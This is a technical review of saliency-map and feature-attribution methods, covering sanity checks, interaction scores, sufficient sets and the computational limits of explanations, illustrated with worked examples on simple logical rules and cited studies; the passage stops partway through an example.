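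Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation can therefore pass the check on a task where the maps should differ. The evidence is limited to example maps from two methods, but it is enough to show that failing on one task doesn't prove a method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld also suggest that the checks may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between methods.

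### Repairing the check

Binder and colleagues also found that the check favors noisy methods such as the gradient. The usual measure of similarity between maps depends on how closely their pixels vary together, so two maps of unrelated noise score near zero, and random noise passes the check easily.

The order of randomisation also matters, because randomising the upper layers first leaves the lower layers with their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomisation. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 network, and areas such as the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore correct, and a method could reduce it further only by becoming less faithful.

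These problems may explain why the check disagrees with other tests. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the check in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Averaging reduced the gap between the best and worst methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

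The other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of a map's scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values, and calculates how much it rises once the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}$$

Pure noise has about the same entropy in both cases, so it scores around 0 and no longer ranks first. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was consistently best across datasets and networks.

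### Passing the check with the wrong explanation

The original and revised checks both ask whether the map depends on the network. Neither compares the map with the rule the network follows. Give the branching rule two weights, *p* and *q*:

$$f = p\,ab + q\,(1-b)\,t$$

With all three features present, the output is *p*. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, with a baseline of 0, both give

$$\phi_a = \frac{p}{2},\qquad \phi_b=\frac{p-q}{2},\qquad \phi_t=\frac{q}{2}$$

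Random values of *p* and *q* change all three scores, so both methods pass. But setting *p* = *q* = 1 gives the same map as before, (½, 0, ½), with half the credit on the unused branch. The map's sensitivity to the weights makes it more misleading here. Changing *q* to −3 moves the score of *t* from ½ to −1½, even though the output stays at 1 and removing *t* alone would still have no effect.

Trained networks provide similar evidence. Grad-CAM passed the original checks and did reasonably well on Kim and colleagues' simple rules, but scored well below their threshold on the complex ones. The randomisation check is still useful for rejecting a method that ignores the network, if the task is suitable.

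### A working definition

Researchers have no agreed standard for robustness to reasoning complexity. The following requirements are a synthesis of criteria that appear separately in the literature.

| Requirement | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy holds from simple to complex rules | average and lowest accuracy on models with known rules |
| Different reasoning gets different explanations | how often people or software can identify the rule from the explanation |
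| The format can state interactions | how well the explanation predicts the output when several features change together |
| Unreliable explanations come with a warning | accuracy of the explanations without a warning, and the share of inputs they cover |
| The result is short enough to use | the length of everything the reader needs, and how quickly and accurately people use it |

For accuracy, let *A*(*r*, *u*) be a method's score for rule *r* on inputs of type *u*, scaled so that an uninformative map gets 0 and a perfect explanation gets 1. With *n* types of input, the two figures to report for each rule are

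$$\text{average}(r)=\frac1n\sum_u A(r,u),\qquad \text{worst}(r)=\min_u A(r,u)$$

SMERF already provides a range of rules for this purpose. The average score alone can hide a serious failure. A method that scores 0.9 on nine types of input and 0.1 on the tenth averages 0.82, but someone whose images are all of the tenth type would get 0.1. The size of the drop in score isn't enough either, because a method that scores 0.1 on every rule has no drop.

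### Telling one rule from another

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the second requirement precise. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction for an input *x*₀ narrows this set to the models that would give the same prediction. Seeing the explanation narrows it again, to the models that would also get the same explanation:

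$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} \subseteq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} \subseteq \mathcal F$$

The explanation is *trivial* if it rules out no further models. To be *informative*, it must also narrow down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

Suppose a user knows that a model follows one of four rules (AND, OR, exclusive-or or the plain average) and sees it output 1 when both features are present. This output rules out exclusive-or. The other three rules produce the same Integrated Gradients map, so the map is trivial. Their gradients differ, so the user can identify the rule from the gradient.

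The gradient loses this advantage when more models are possible. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one known to stay within a tiny distance of some linear function. A small wiggle can give such a function any slope at *x*₀ without changing its predictions on the other sampled inputs. The sign of a non-zero gradient still shows the direction of the model's response to very small changes in the input, but the region where this holds may contain no other input that the user will ever see.

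SHAP has the same problem with decision trees. It is uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if the depth is limited. Günther and colleagues conjecture more generally that a model has useful explanations for all its predictions only if it is already simple.

Their theorems, which concern tabular data and very broad classes of models, show that what a user can learn from an explanation depends on what the user already knows about the model's complexity. They don't show that a trained network's explanations are uninformative, because a trained network isn't an arbitrary member of such a class.

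An experimenter can test this requirement by training networks on different rules and selecting inputs for which the networks give the same answer. People or software then have to identify each network's rule from its explanation. They can't infer the rule from the answer because all the networks give the same one.

### Interactions, warnings and length

Grouped attribution can describe AND exactly by giving the pair of features a single score of 1. Another format is the *sufficient set*, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. When both features are present, AND needs the set {*a*, *b*}, while either feature alone is enough for OR. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's behaviour better than additive scores did.

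Sufficient sets lose information too. For example, AND and the rule "*a* and *b* match" both output 1 when the two features are present, and the only sufficient set for each is {*a*, *b*}. Yet removing both features changes the output of AND but not of the matching rule. A test of the explanation format should therefore change several features at once and check whether the explanation predicts the result.

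A warning has to rely on something the user can compute without knowing the right answer. One possibility is to add information about how quickly the model's behaviour changes near the input. If the gradient can't change faster than a known rate β, then for any step δ away from *x*

$$\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big|\le \tfrac12\,\beta\,\|\delta\|^2$$

With β = 2, a prediction from the gradient is off by at most 0.01 for a step of length 0.1, but could be off by 1 for a step of length 1. A user who knows β therefore knows how far to trust the map. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the function has a limit of this kind, or if the user learns that the gradient is stable around the input. However, finding a useful value of β for a large network is hard.

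The limit on length is necessary because a long enough explanation can always be correct. As Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, the whole input is always a sufficient set for its own prediction. The length should include any instructions the reader needs. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* reports large gaps between the apparent length of explanations and their length with omitted instructions counted.

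### Highlighting everything, and abstaining

A method that gives every white pixel in SMERF's images the same score would be useless, but its lowest share of the score on relevant objects wouldn't fall as the rule became more complex. If the letter covers 247 pixels, as in the earlier calculation, that share is 0.28 for the simple big-box rule and 0.29 for Complex-CR2. The method fails the other requirements because its map is the same for every rule, can't represent an interaction and never carries a warning. Its accuracy is 0 throughout when scaled against an uninformative map. In the terms of Günther and colleagues, its explanations are trivial because they depend only on the input.

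A method that always answers "no reliable explanation" never gives a wrong explanation, so its accuracy looks perfect unless the tester also reports that it explains 0 per cent of inputs. Such a method is also trivial, because it gives the same answer for every model.

Abstaining only in some cases is more useful. Suppose a method removes *a* and *b* separately and then together, and returns a map only if the separate effects add up to the joint one. It gives (½, ½) for the average and abstains on AND and OR. A user who receives a map now knows that the features don't interact. An abstention rules out the average, but the user still can't tell AND from OR. Such a method meets the requirements for accuracy and warnings but can't explain complex reasoning.

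A method that abstains when the model's reasoning is too complex is more useful the less often it has to abstain. If a model follows simple rules on 90 of 100 images, a method that abstains on the other ten may be all a user needs. If the model follows simple rules on only ten, the user will usually need another method. Testing for interactions also gets harder with more features, because checking only pairs could miss an interaction among three.

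### The description-length limit

Even an ideal method can't make an explanation both very short and exact for every model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a program that takes the same inputs as the model and tries to give the same outputs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*f*) of a model *f* is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that any explanation *g* whose own complexity is smaller than this, by more than a fixed constant, must disagree with the model on at least one input:

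$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } x$$

If *g* agreed with *f* everywhere, the program for *g* would also compute *f*. This is impossible, because the program for *g* is shorter than the shortest program that computes *f*.

But the theorem can hold even if an explanation is wrong on only one input. Suppose a model classifies 64 × 64 black-and-white images by whether more than half of the pixels are white, but gives the opposite answer for 1,000 images chosen at random. Listing the exceptions takes about four million bits, so an exact description has to be roughly that long. The explanation "more than half of the pixels are white" is correct for all the other 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ − 1,000 images. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) makes a related point about models that output probabilities. The limit rules out a perfect match, but doesn't determine how the error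 depends on the length of the explanation.

Complex reasoning also doesn't always need a long description. For example, a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 features are present has an interaction among all 20, but one sentence describes it exactly. So the theorem doesn't prevent a method from explaining high-order interactions, as long as the method's explanation format can express them.

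Explaining a single prediction is easier still, because the explanation only has to hold near one input. Rao proves that the best local explanations of a given length have, on average, no more error than the best explanation of the whole model of that length. For example, when *b* is present in the branching rule, "the output equals *a*" is an exact explanation and is shorter than the full rule.

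This reduction in length counts only if the reader can tell where the explanation applies. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* argues that local explanations are shorter only when the rule for selecting the region is itself simple, and that approximate explanations are shorter only when the set of errors is simple. "When *b* is present" is a simple rule for selecting a region. The short rule for white pixels has 1,000 random exceptions, so it works as an approximation but can't be made exact without a long list of those exceptions.

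### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

A short explanation may exist and still be hard to find. Barceló and colleagues studied the search for the smallest sufficient set in three kinds of model with binary features:

| Model | Finding the smallest sufficient set | Checking a given set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | NP-complete | polynomial time |
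| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and probably can't be solved in polynomial time even by a program that could get instant answers to NP problems.

The linear case is easy because the features can be sorted by weight. Suppose a model outputs 1 when 5*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* ≥ 7, and all four features are present in the input. In the worst case, every feature outside the chosen set is absent, so the chosen weights must reach 7 on their own. Adding the largest weights first gives {*a*, *b*}, with a total of 8.

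The effect of one free feature in a network can depend on all the others, so a simple search has to try many sets of features and, for each set, many settings of the remaining features. With 30 binary features, there are 142,506 sets of five, and each leaves about 34 million settings to check, for a total of roughly 4.8 trillion runs of the model.

Interactions between features cause much of this difficulty. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) compares networks that add up a separate subnetwork for each feature with networks whose subnetworks can also combine a few features. In the first kind, a search can find the smallest sufficient set using a number of verification queries that grows only linearly with the number of features. Each query checks whether the network's output can cross a given limit within a range of inputs. Once subnetworks combine features, the problem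 is as hard as for networks in general, even if each subnetwork can combine only a small, fixed number of them. A more expressive format for explanations doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *Explainability via Short Formulas* proves that finding the shortest logical formula to explain a single verdict is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level that contains Σ₂ᵖ.

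These worst-case results about finding the *smallest* explanation don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases, or that a slightly larger explanation would be useless. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, describe a simpler search that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as the remaining set is still sufficient. For "*a*, or both *b* and *c*", with all three present, dropping *a* first leaves {*b*, *c*}. This is a correct explanation and neither feature can be dropped, although {*a*} alone would have been smaller. Each step requires checking whether the remaining set is sufficient, which is itself hard for large networks.

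Finding a set that is only close to the smallest is still hard in the worst case. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded multiple of the smallest size when explaining a single prediction. Surprisingly, efficient algorithms can give such a guarantee when explaining a model's average behaviour on a fixed dataset.

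Checking that a proposed explanation is *approximately* true is much easier. Someone can hold the chosen features fixed, fill in the others at random 1,000 times and run the model each time. If the prediction never changes, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would change in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such cases. The same number of runs is enough however many features the model has. However, filling in the other features unrealistically could make a poor explanation look good. The set of chosen features may also be too large to be useful. For the model that checks whether an odd number of its 20 features are present, every sufficient set contains all 20, so a better search algorithm wouldn't help, but a different format for the explanation would.

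## Methods that try to keep explanations accurate for complex models

One alternative to ordinary saliency maps assigns separate scores to combinations of features. Other methods look for a part of the input that is enough for the prediction, retrain the model so that its maps improve, or test the model directly to answer a specific question. Few researchers have tried any of these on a series of increasingly complex rules, as Kim and colleagues did with ordinary maps, so this section uses small rules worked out by hand to fill some of the gaps.

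### Scores for combinations of features

For a set *u* of features, let *f*(*T*) be the output when only the features in *T* are present. The *interaction term* of *u* is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in *u* is present:

$$\phi_u=\sum_{T\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|T|}\,\big[f(T)-f(\varnothing)\big]$$

For a single feature, this is how much that feature alone changes the baseline output. For two features, it is the interaction *I*(*a*, *b*) defined earlier.

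| Rule | *a* | *b* | *a* and *b* together | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | (½, ½) |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 | (½, ½) |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | −2 | (0, 0) |

The four rules all have different terms. Shapley values add half of the shared term to each feature's own term, which is why the map for exclusive-or is blank. Software for *SHAP interaction values* keeps the two parts separate in a grid. For exclusive-or, the grid has 1 in each feature's own cell and −1 in each of the two cells for the pair.

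The branching rule "if *b*, use *a*; otherwise use *t*" can be written as *t* + *ab* − *bt*, so it also has a short list of terms: 1 for *t*, 1 for *a* and *b* together, and −1 for *b* and *t* together. A reader can work out the output for any combination of features from this list, which the map (½, 0, ½) did not allow.

The drawback is the number of terms. With *d* features there are 2^d − 1 of them. Twenty features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 terms in all. An image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples. Methods such as *SPEX* get around this by assuming that only a few terms matter. Most software instead stops at pairs and averages each pair's interaction over the possible settings of the other features:

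$$I_{ab}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})+v(S)\big]$$

*S* runs over all sets of features that contain neither *a* nor *b*. For exclusive-or, the average is again −2. But for a product of three features, each pair interacts only if the third feature is present, so each pair gets an average of ½. The grid then splits the model's single three-way interaction into three pairwise ones, just as scores for single features split up an interaction between two features.

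Some users want a single number per feature, which requires dividing the shared terms between features. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to dividing them equally, because one feature may enable an interaction that another only benefits from. They split each feature's move from baseline to input into small steps and compute Shapley values for the steps. As the steps shrink, the result approaches Integrated Gradients. For *a*²*b*, with both features moving from 0 to 1, the shares become ⅔ and ⅓ instead of ½ and ½. On a credit dataset, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases. For AND, the shares remain ½ and ½, so a reader who sees only the totals still can't tell AND from the average.

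### Labels for how a feature acts

Even a correct list of numbers can be hard to interpret. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example that uses all four combinations of two features as the baseline. For OR with both features present, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, which means that the features can replace each other. For AND with *a* present and *b* absent, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, which means that *b* has blocked *a*. The separate effect of *a* is also the same in both cases, at 0.25, so only the separate effect of *b*, which is 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND, distinguishes them.

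Oh's remedy is to label what each feature does. For each feature, the method takes a row of training data and runs the model on four inputs:

1. the input to be explained;
2. the same input with this feature's value taken from the training row;
3. the training row with this feature's value taken from the input;
4. the training row itself.

The difference between the first two outputs is the feature's effect in context. The difference between the last two is its effect alone. Comparing the second with the fourth shows how much the other features achieve without it. The method averages these effects over many training rows and then chooses a label. With a baseline of zeros, the labels for *a* are:

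| Rule | Effect of *a* alone | Effect of *a* in context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | amplified |
| OR | 1 | 0 | redundant |
| Average | ½ | ½ | standalone |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | reversed |

A feature can also be labeled *gated* if it has lost its effect and the other features don't make up for it, as when a condition isn't met, or *inactive* if it has no noticeable effect either way.

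Oh tested how well the method finds interacting pairs of features on formulas that included an additive rule, exclusive-or, a product of three features and a conditional rule. This is closer to a test of rising complexity than most work in this area. When the formula was the model, the method found almost every pair. On models trained on data from the formulas, between 86 and 91 per cent of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 94 to 95 per cent for an established Shapley interaction method. The gap came mainly from rules with two separate interactions and the conditional rule. Both methods scored only pairs, so neither had to report the three-way product as a single interaction.

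The labels were better than the interaction values at identifying the kind of interaction. In a separate test on trained models, they were right for 98 per cent of amplified features, 76 per cent of gated ones and 74 per cent of redundant ones. Labels based only on a feature's own interaction values never separated gated features from redundant ones. But when Oh applied the same rules to Shapley interaction values and included the total score of the other features, the labels were about as accurate. The improvement therefore comes from this extra comparison, which users of existing interaction software could adopt.

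In a model of medical costs, such a decomposition separated the large effect of smoking alone from its interaction with body-mass index. The interaction raised the predicted cost by an average of $7,198 for smokers with an index of 30 or more, and lowered it by $8,804 for those below 30. In four real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels.

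The branching rule is harder for this method. When all three features are present, it labels *a* as amplified, *t* as redundant and *b* as inactive. The label for *t* is defensible, since *a* supplies the output without it. But *b* has no average effect alone or in context, so it looks irrelevant even though it selected *a* and switched off *t*. The labels are the same whether the baseline is all zeros or all eight possible inputs. The method's optional scores for pairs do show *b*'s role, with 1 for *a* and *b* and −1 for *b* and *t* under the baseline of zeros, so users should not rely on the labels alone.

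Labelling *p* features with *n* training rows takes about 3*np* runs of the model. With 100 rows, that is 2,500 runs for a table with eight columns and about 15 million for the pixels of a standard 224 × 224 image. The method is practical for tables, and perhaps for images divided into large regions.

The interaction formulas in *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) need checking before use. The paper defines a feature's "main effect" as the drop in output when only that feature changes, and calculates the interaction between two features by subtracting their main effects from the drop when both change. For AND, this gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, which the paper's guide classes as suppressive. For OR, it gives 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, which the guide classes as synergistic. Both labels are the wrong way round, a problem the four-input version avoids because it measures a feature's separate effect with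 the other features at their baseline values.

### Scores for groups

Instead of listing every combination, a method can learn a few useful groups for each input. This is the approach of Sum-of-Parts, the system that You and colleagues built after proving their limits on single-feature scores. An attention module, a network component that learns which parts of an input to weigh most, proposes up to 20 groups, each containing the top 20 per cent of the features by one set of scores. The original network, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with everything else hidden. A second attention module gives most groups a weight of zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum:

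$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,h(g_i\odot x)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is a mask that keeps group *i*, *h* is the original network and *c*ᵢ is the group's weight. The explanation consists of the groups and their contributions, and it is exact because the system actually adds those contributions.

However, this explanation describes the new system, not the original network, which combined all the features at once. The two can give different answers. You et al. report that Sum-of-Parts was more accurate than earlier additive models of this kind on image and text tasks. It requires training two extra modules and running the network up to 20 times per prediction.

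In theory, groups solve the problem, because You et al. prove that a rule written as a sum of *m* products needs at most *m* groups for its deletion and insertion errors to be zero. Exclusive-or needs three groups, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, with contributions of 1, 1 and −2. But Sum-of-Parts can't produce this explanation from a network that computes exclusive-or, because the network outputs 0 for {*a*, *b*} and the weights can't be negative. It can get the right answer by giving all the weight to {*a*, *b*}, but the reader then learns only that this pair of features led to an output of 0.

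The same thing happens with AND, OR and the average. If the system puts all its weight on {*a*, *b*}, each gets the same explanation, one group with a contribution of 1. The explanation doesn't show what the network does with the features inside a group. Larger groups hide more, and a single group containing the whole input would be exact for any model. The limit of 20 per cent prevents this, but one group may still cover 39 of 196 patches. You and colleagues computed their error bounds for products of increasing size, but their experiments with real images and texts don't vary the complexity of a known rule.

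### Finding a part that is enough

Subset methods search for one region that preserves the prediction by itself. *SEAMS*, introduced by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, does this separately for each image:

1. Run the network on the original image and store the output, such as the probability of a class.
2. Start with a mask that keeps a quarter of every pixel's content.
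3. Fill in what the mask removes with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.
4. Crop, rotate or recolour the result slightly, run the network on it, and measure how far the output has moved.
5. Adjust the mask to reduce this difference and the amount of the image it keeps, then repeat.

If *y** is the stored output, *x̃* the mixed image, *A* a random alteration and α the share of the image that the mask may keep, the method minimises

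$$\mathbb{E}_A\big\|g(A(\tilde x))-y^*\big\|^2+\lambda\alpha$$

where *g* is the network and λ sets the penalty for keeping more. Masks usually end up almost black and white, because pixels compete for a limited budget.

In the main test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of each image's pixels and filled in the rest with estimates based on neighbouring pixels. A Vision Transformer still gave its original class an average probability of 74 per cent with *SEAMS*, compared with 51 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 14 per cent for SmoothGrad. This is a clear improvement at the task *SEAMS* is designed for. *SEAMS* took 6,000 runs of the network and 49 seconds per image. A much shorter search took 5 seconds and scored higher, at 80 per cent, because longer searches produce smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels.

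*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents LIMA, a step-by-step search that ranks the regions of an image. It repeatedly adds the region that most improves a combined score for confidence and similarity to the full image. With 50 regions, the simple version of this search considers 1,275 candidates instead of about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. LIMA is 1.6 times as fast as the simple version because it also builds the end of the ranking from regions that contribute little. Across eight large models and six datasets, it improved the standard insertion and deletion scores by averages of 36 and 40 per cent.

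When a model gives the wrong answer for an image, LIMA can also find a region that leads the model to the right answer if the rest of the image is hidden. This suggests that something in the hidden part caused the error. Knowing that may be more useful to a developer than a heatmap of the wrong answer.

Step-by-step searches have trouble with joint conditions. If a model needs both *a* and *b*, adding either one alone doesn't change its confidence, so the search can't use confidence to distinguish them from irrelevant regions. For a product of ten features, confidence stays the same until nine are in place and the tenth is added. LIMA's other criteria may help in such cases, but Chen, Liang and colleagues did not test it on known rules. They found that interactions between regions became more complex as models and their training data grew, and when models made mistakes. If this holds generally,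 the search becomes less reliable in the cases where users most need an explanation.

### What a sufficient mask leaves out

A mask can be enough for a prediction without showing everything the model would respond to. Under the OR rule, either *a* or *b* alone is enough, so a search for the smallest mask returns only one of them, and a user could easily conclude that the model ignores the other. If *a* is a tumour and *b* is a hospital tag, the mask might show only the tumour, although the tag alone would lead to the same diagnosis.

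Different networks produce very different masks for the same image. Trędowicz and colleagues found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33 between the masks for a Vision Transformer and a convolutional network, while masks from repeated searches on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. This is plausible, but each network may also have several sufficient regions. According to the published procedure, every search starts from the same uniform mask, so repeated searches could agree even if a network has other sufficient regions.

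A mask also doesn't show how its parts work together. For example, AND and the average can both produce the mask {*a*, *b*}. For exclusive-or with both features present, even an empty mask preserves the prediction, because the output is 0 whether both features are present or neither is. The formal sufficient sets discussed earlier avoid this empty-mask problem because they must guarantee the output for *every* setting of the other features. *SEAMS* tests only one kind of replacement, so Trędowicz and colleagues describe a mask as sufficient only in combination with the material that fills the gaps.

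### Training a model to have clearer maps

The methods so far take the model as given and change the explanation. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, keep the gradient and Integrated Gradients and change the model. They use adversarial training, in which each training step first looks for a small change to the image that increases the network's error, and then teaches the network to resist it. They also add a block that blurs the network's internal grids *A* after an early layer, and adds the result back to the originals:

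$$A_{\text{new}}=A+\text{Mix}\big(\text{Blur}(A)\big)$$

"Mix" means a learned recombination of the grids. The blur is meant to remove abrupt changes that would make the gradient jump between similar images. The students in the last two rows received gradient maps for CIFAR-10 and for small pictures of clothing.

| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
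| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity of gradient maps, CIFAR-10 (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness of gradient maps, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Students: the map gives enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Students: I trust the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

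Sparsity is high when a few pixels have most of the score. The faithfulness score is higher when deleting the top pixels hurts the network's performance more. Adversarial training raised the faithfulness score on CIFAR-10, but on the clothing images it lowered the score for Integrated Gradients from 0.32 to 0.28. It also made the maps change more relative to small changes in the output, and the blur partly reversed this effect.

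The 65 students, who all had experience in computer vision, clearly preferred the new maps, and 58 per cent chose the version with blur as the easiest to understand. But they only rated the maps and didn't use them to make a decision. The cleaner maps raised their trust in the classifications by more than a point, even though the network's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on both datasets they saw.

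### Why the maps become sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason for the cleaner maps. For a linear model with weights *w*, suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging attack changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which moves the output by

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

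Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are also the model's gradient, and this kind of penalty tends to push small weights to exactly zero.

Suppose a signal *s* appears in one pixel as 2*s* and in another as *s*. The weights (0.4, 0.2) recover *s*, since 0.8*s* + 0.2*s* = *s*, and so do the weights (0.5, 0). The absolute weights add up to 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so adversarial training favours the second model, which gives the weaker pixel a weight of zero.

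Lunk and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a closely related training objective. As the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances a small average gradient against a measure of the network's complexity. In their experiments with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, training against stronger attacks produced sparser gradient maps. On CIFAR-10, this did not happen when they limited the attacks' total size instead of the change to each pixel. These results support the explanation, although the proof doesn't cover deep networks or the most common form of adversarial training.

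### Did the reasoning become simpler?

In the two-pixel example, the sparser map reflects a change in the model itself, which uses one pixel instead of two. Real networks may lose accuracy partly because they gave up useful features.

A model that responds to fewer pixels doesn't necessarily combine them more simply. Suppose a model computes *ab*, where *a* and *b* are two pixels out of thousands. When both equal 1, the gradient is 1 for each of them and 0 for every other pixel. The map is very sparse, but the effect of each pixel depends entirely on the other. In SMERF, maps remained worse for complex rules even with adversarial training.

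Lunk and colleagues also point out that the objective favours a gradient of exactly zero for many images, with nonzero gradients only near the boundary between classes. A gradient map of such an image would be blank even though the network has recognised something in it, as in the earlier example of an output that had levelled off.

Pruning removes the smallest weights from a network. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network on ImageNette, removed some of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. They repeated this to remove up to 70 per cent of the weights, and accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 per cent. Gradient maps were most faithful with 20 per cent of the weights removed, and Integrated Gradients maps with 50 to 70 per cent removed.

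Suwal and colleagues also grouped image patches by the activity they cause inside the network. For the class "parachute", the full network's groups were easy to recognise, such as bright canopies against blue sky. With 30 per cent of the weights removed, canopies began to share groups with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70 per cent most groups were mixed or irrelevant. Integrated Gradients had its best faithfulness scores when the network's internal patterns were hardest to interpret. The researchers inspected only one class by eye, but the result suggests that a smaller network or a better map does not necessarily mean simpler reasoning.

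None of these studies measured interactions before and after the change in training. Brendel and Bethge's test for interactions between patches would be a more direct way to answer the question.

### A language model built for attribution

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take the idea of changing the model and apply it to text. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, to reconstruct hidden words. Most attribution methods replace a missing word with something that rarely or never appeared in its place during training. Because Steerling was trained with hidden words, hiding a word provides a familiar baseline for missing information.

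The model also has a layer of human-readable concepts just before its output. To train this layer, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. A user can therefore trace an answer to concepts, and strengthen or suppress a concept to see what changes.

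Adding the concept layer reduced performance moderately. Steerling's average benchmark result was within about 10 per cent of the results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments that varied training computation by a factor of about a thousand, the reduction did not grow with more computation, and the model became better at predicting concepts.

This exact sum covers only the last step. The concept "negative opinion" may make a fixed contribution to the next token, but whether "not good" activates that concept depends on both words and on how the earlier layers process them. The familiar baseline doesn't solve this problem either. If an output requires two words together, hiding either or both gives the same results as the AND rule, and a map with one score per word is again (½, ½). Better baselines make such scores less arbitrary, but showing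 conditional reasoning requires a different format.

### Suppressors in non-linear models

The methods above all try to show which features a model uses. A scientist may instead want to know which features carry information about the label. A faithful map can mislead them, because it may highlight a suppressor variable, which the model uses only to cancel noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which addresses this problem by extending the older Pattern method to non-linear models.

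It starts with an ordinary explanation, such as one from LIME, and treats the scores *w* as a linear model that imitates the network near the input. Next, it takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and computes the linear model's output *ỹ* = *w* · *x* for each. Finally, it scores each feature by how closely it varies with that output:

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

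Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with a version of exclusive-or. The label depends on whether two hidden signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, have the same sign. The model sees three features, two of which contain noise *d*:

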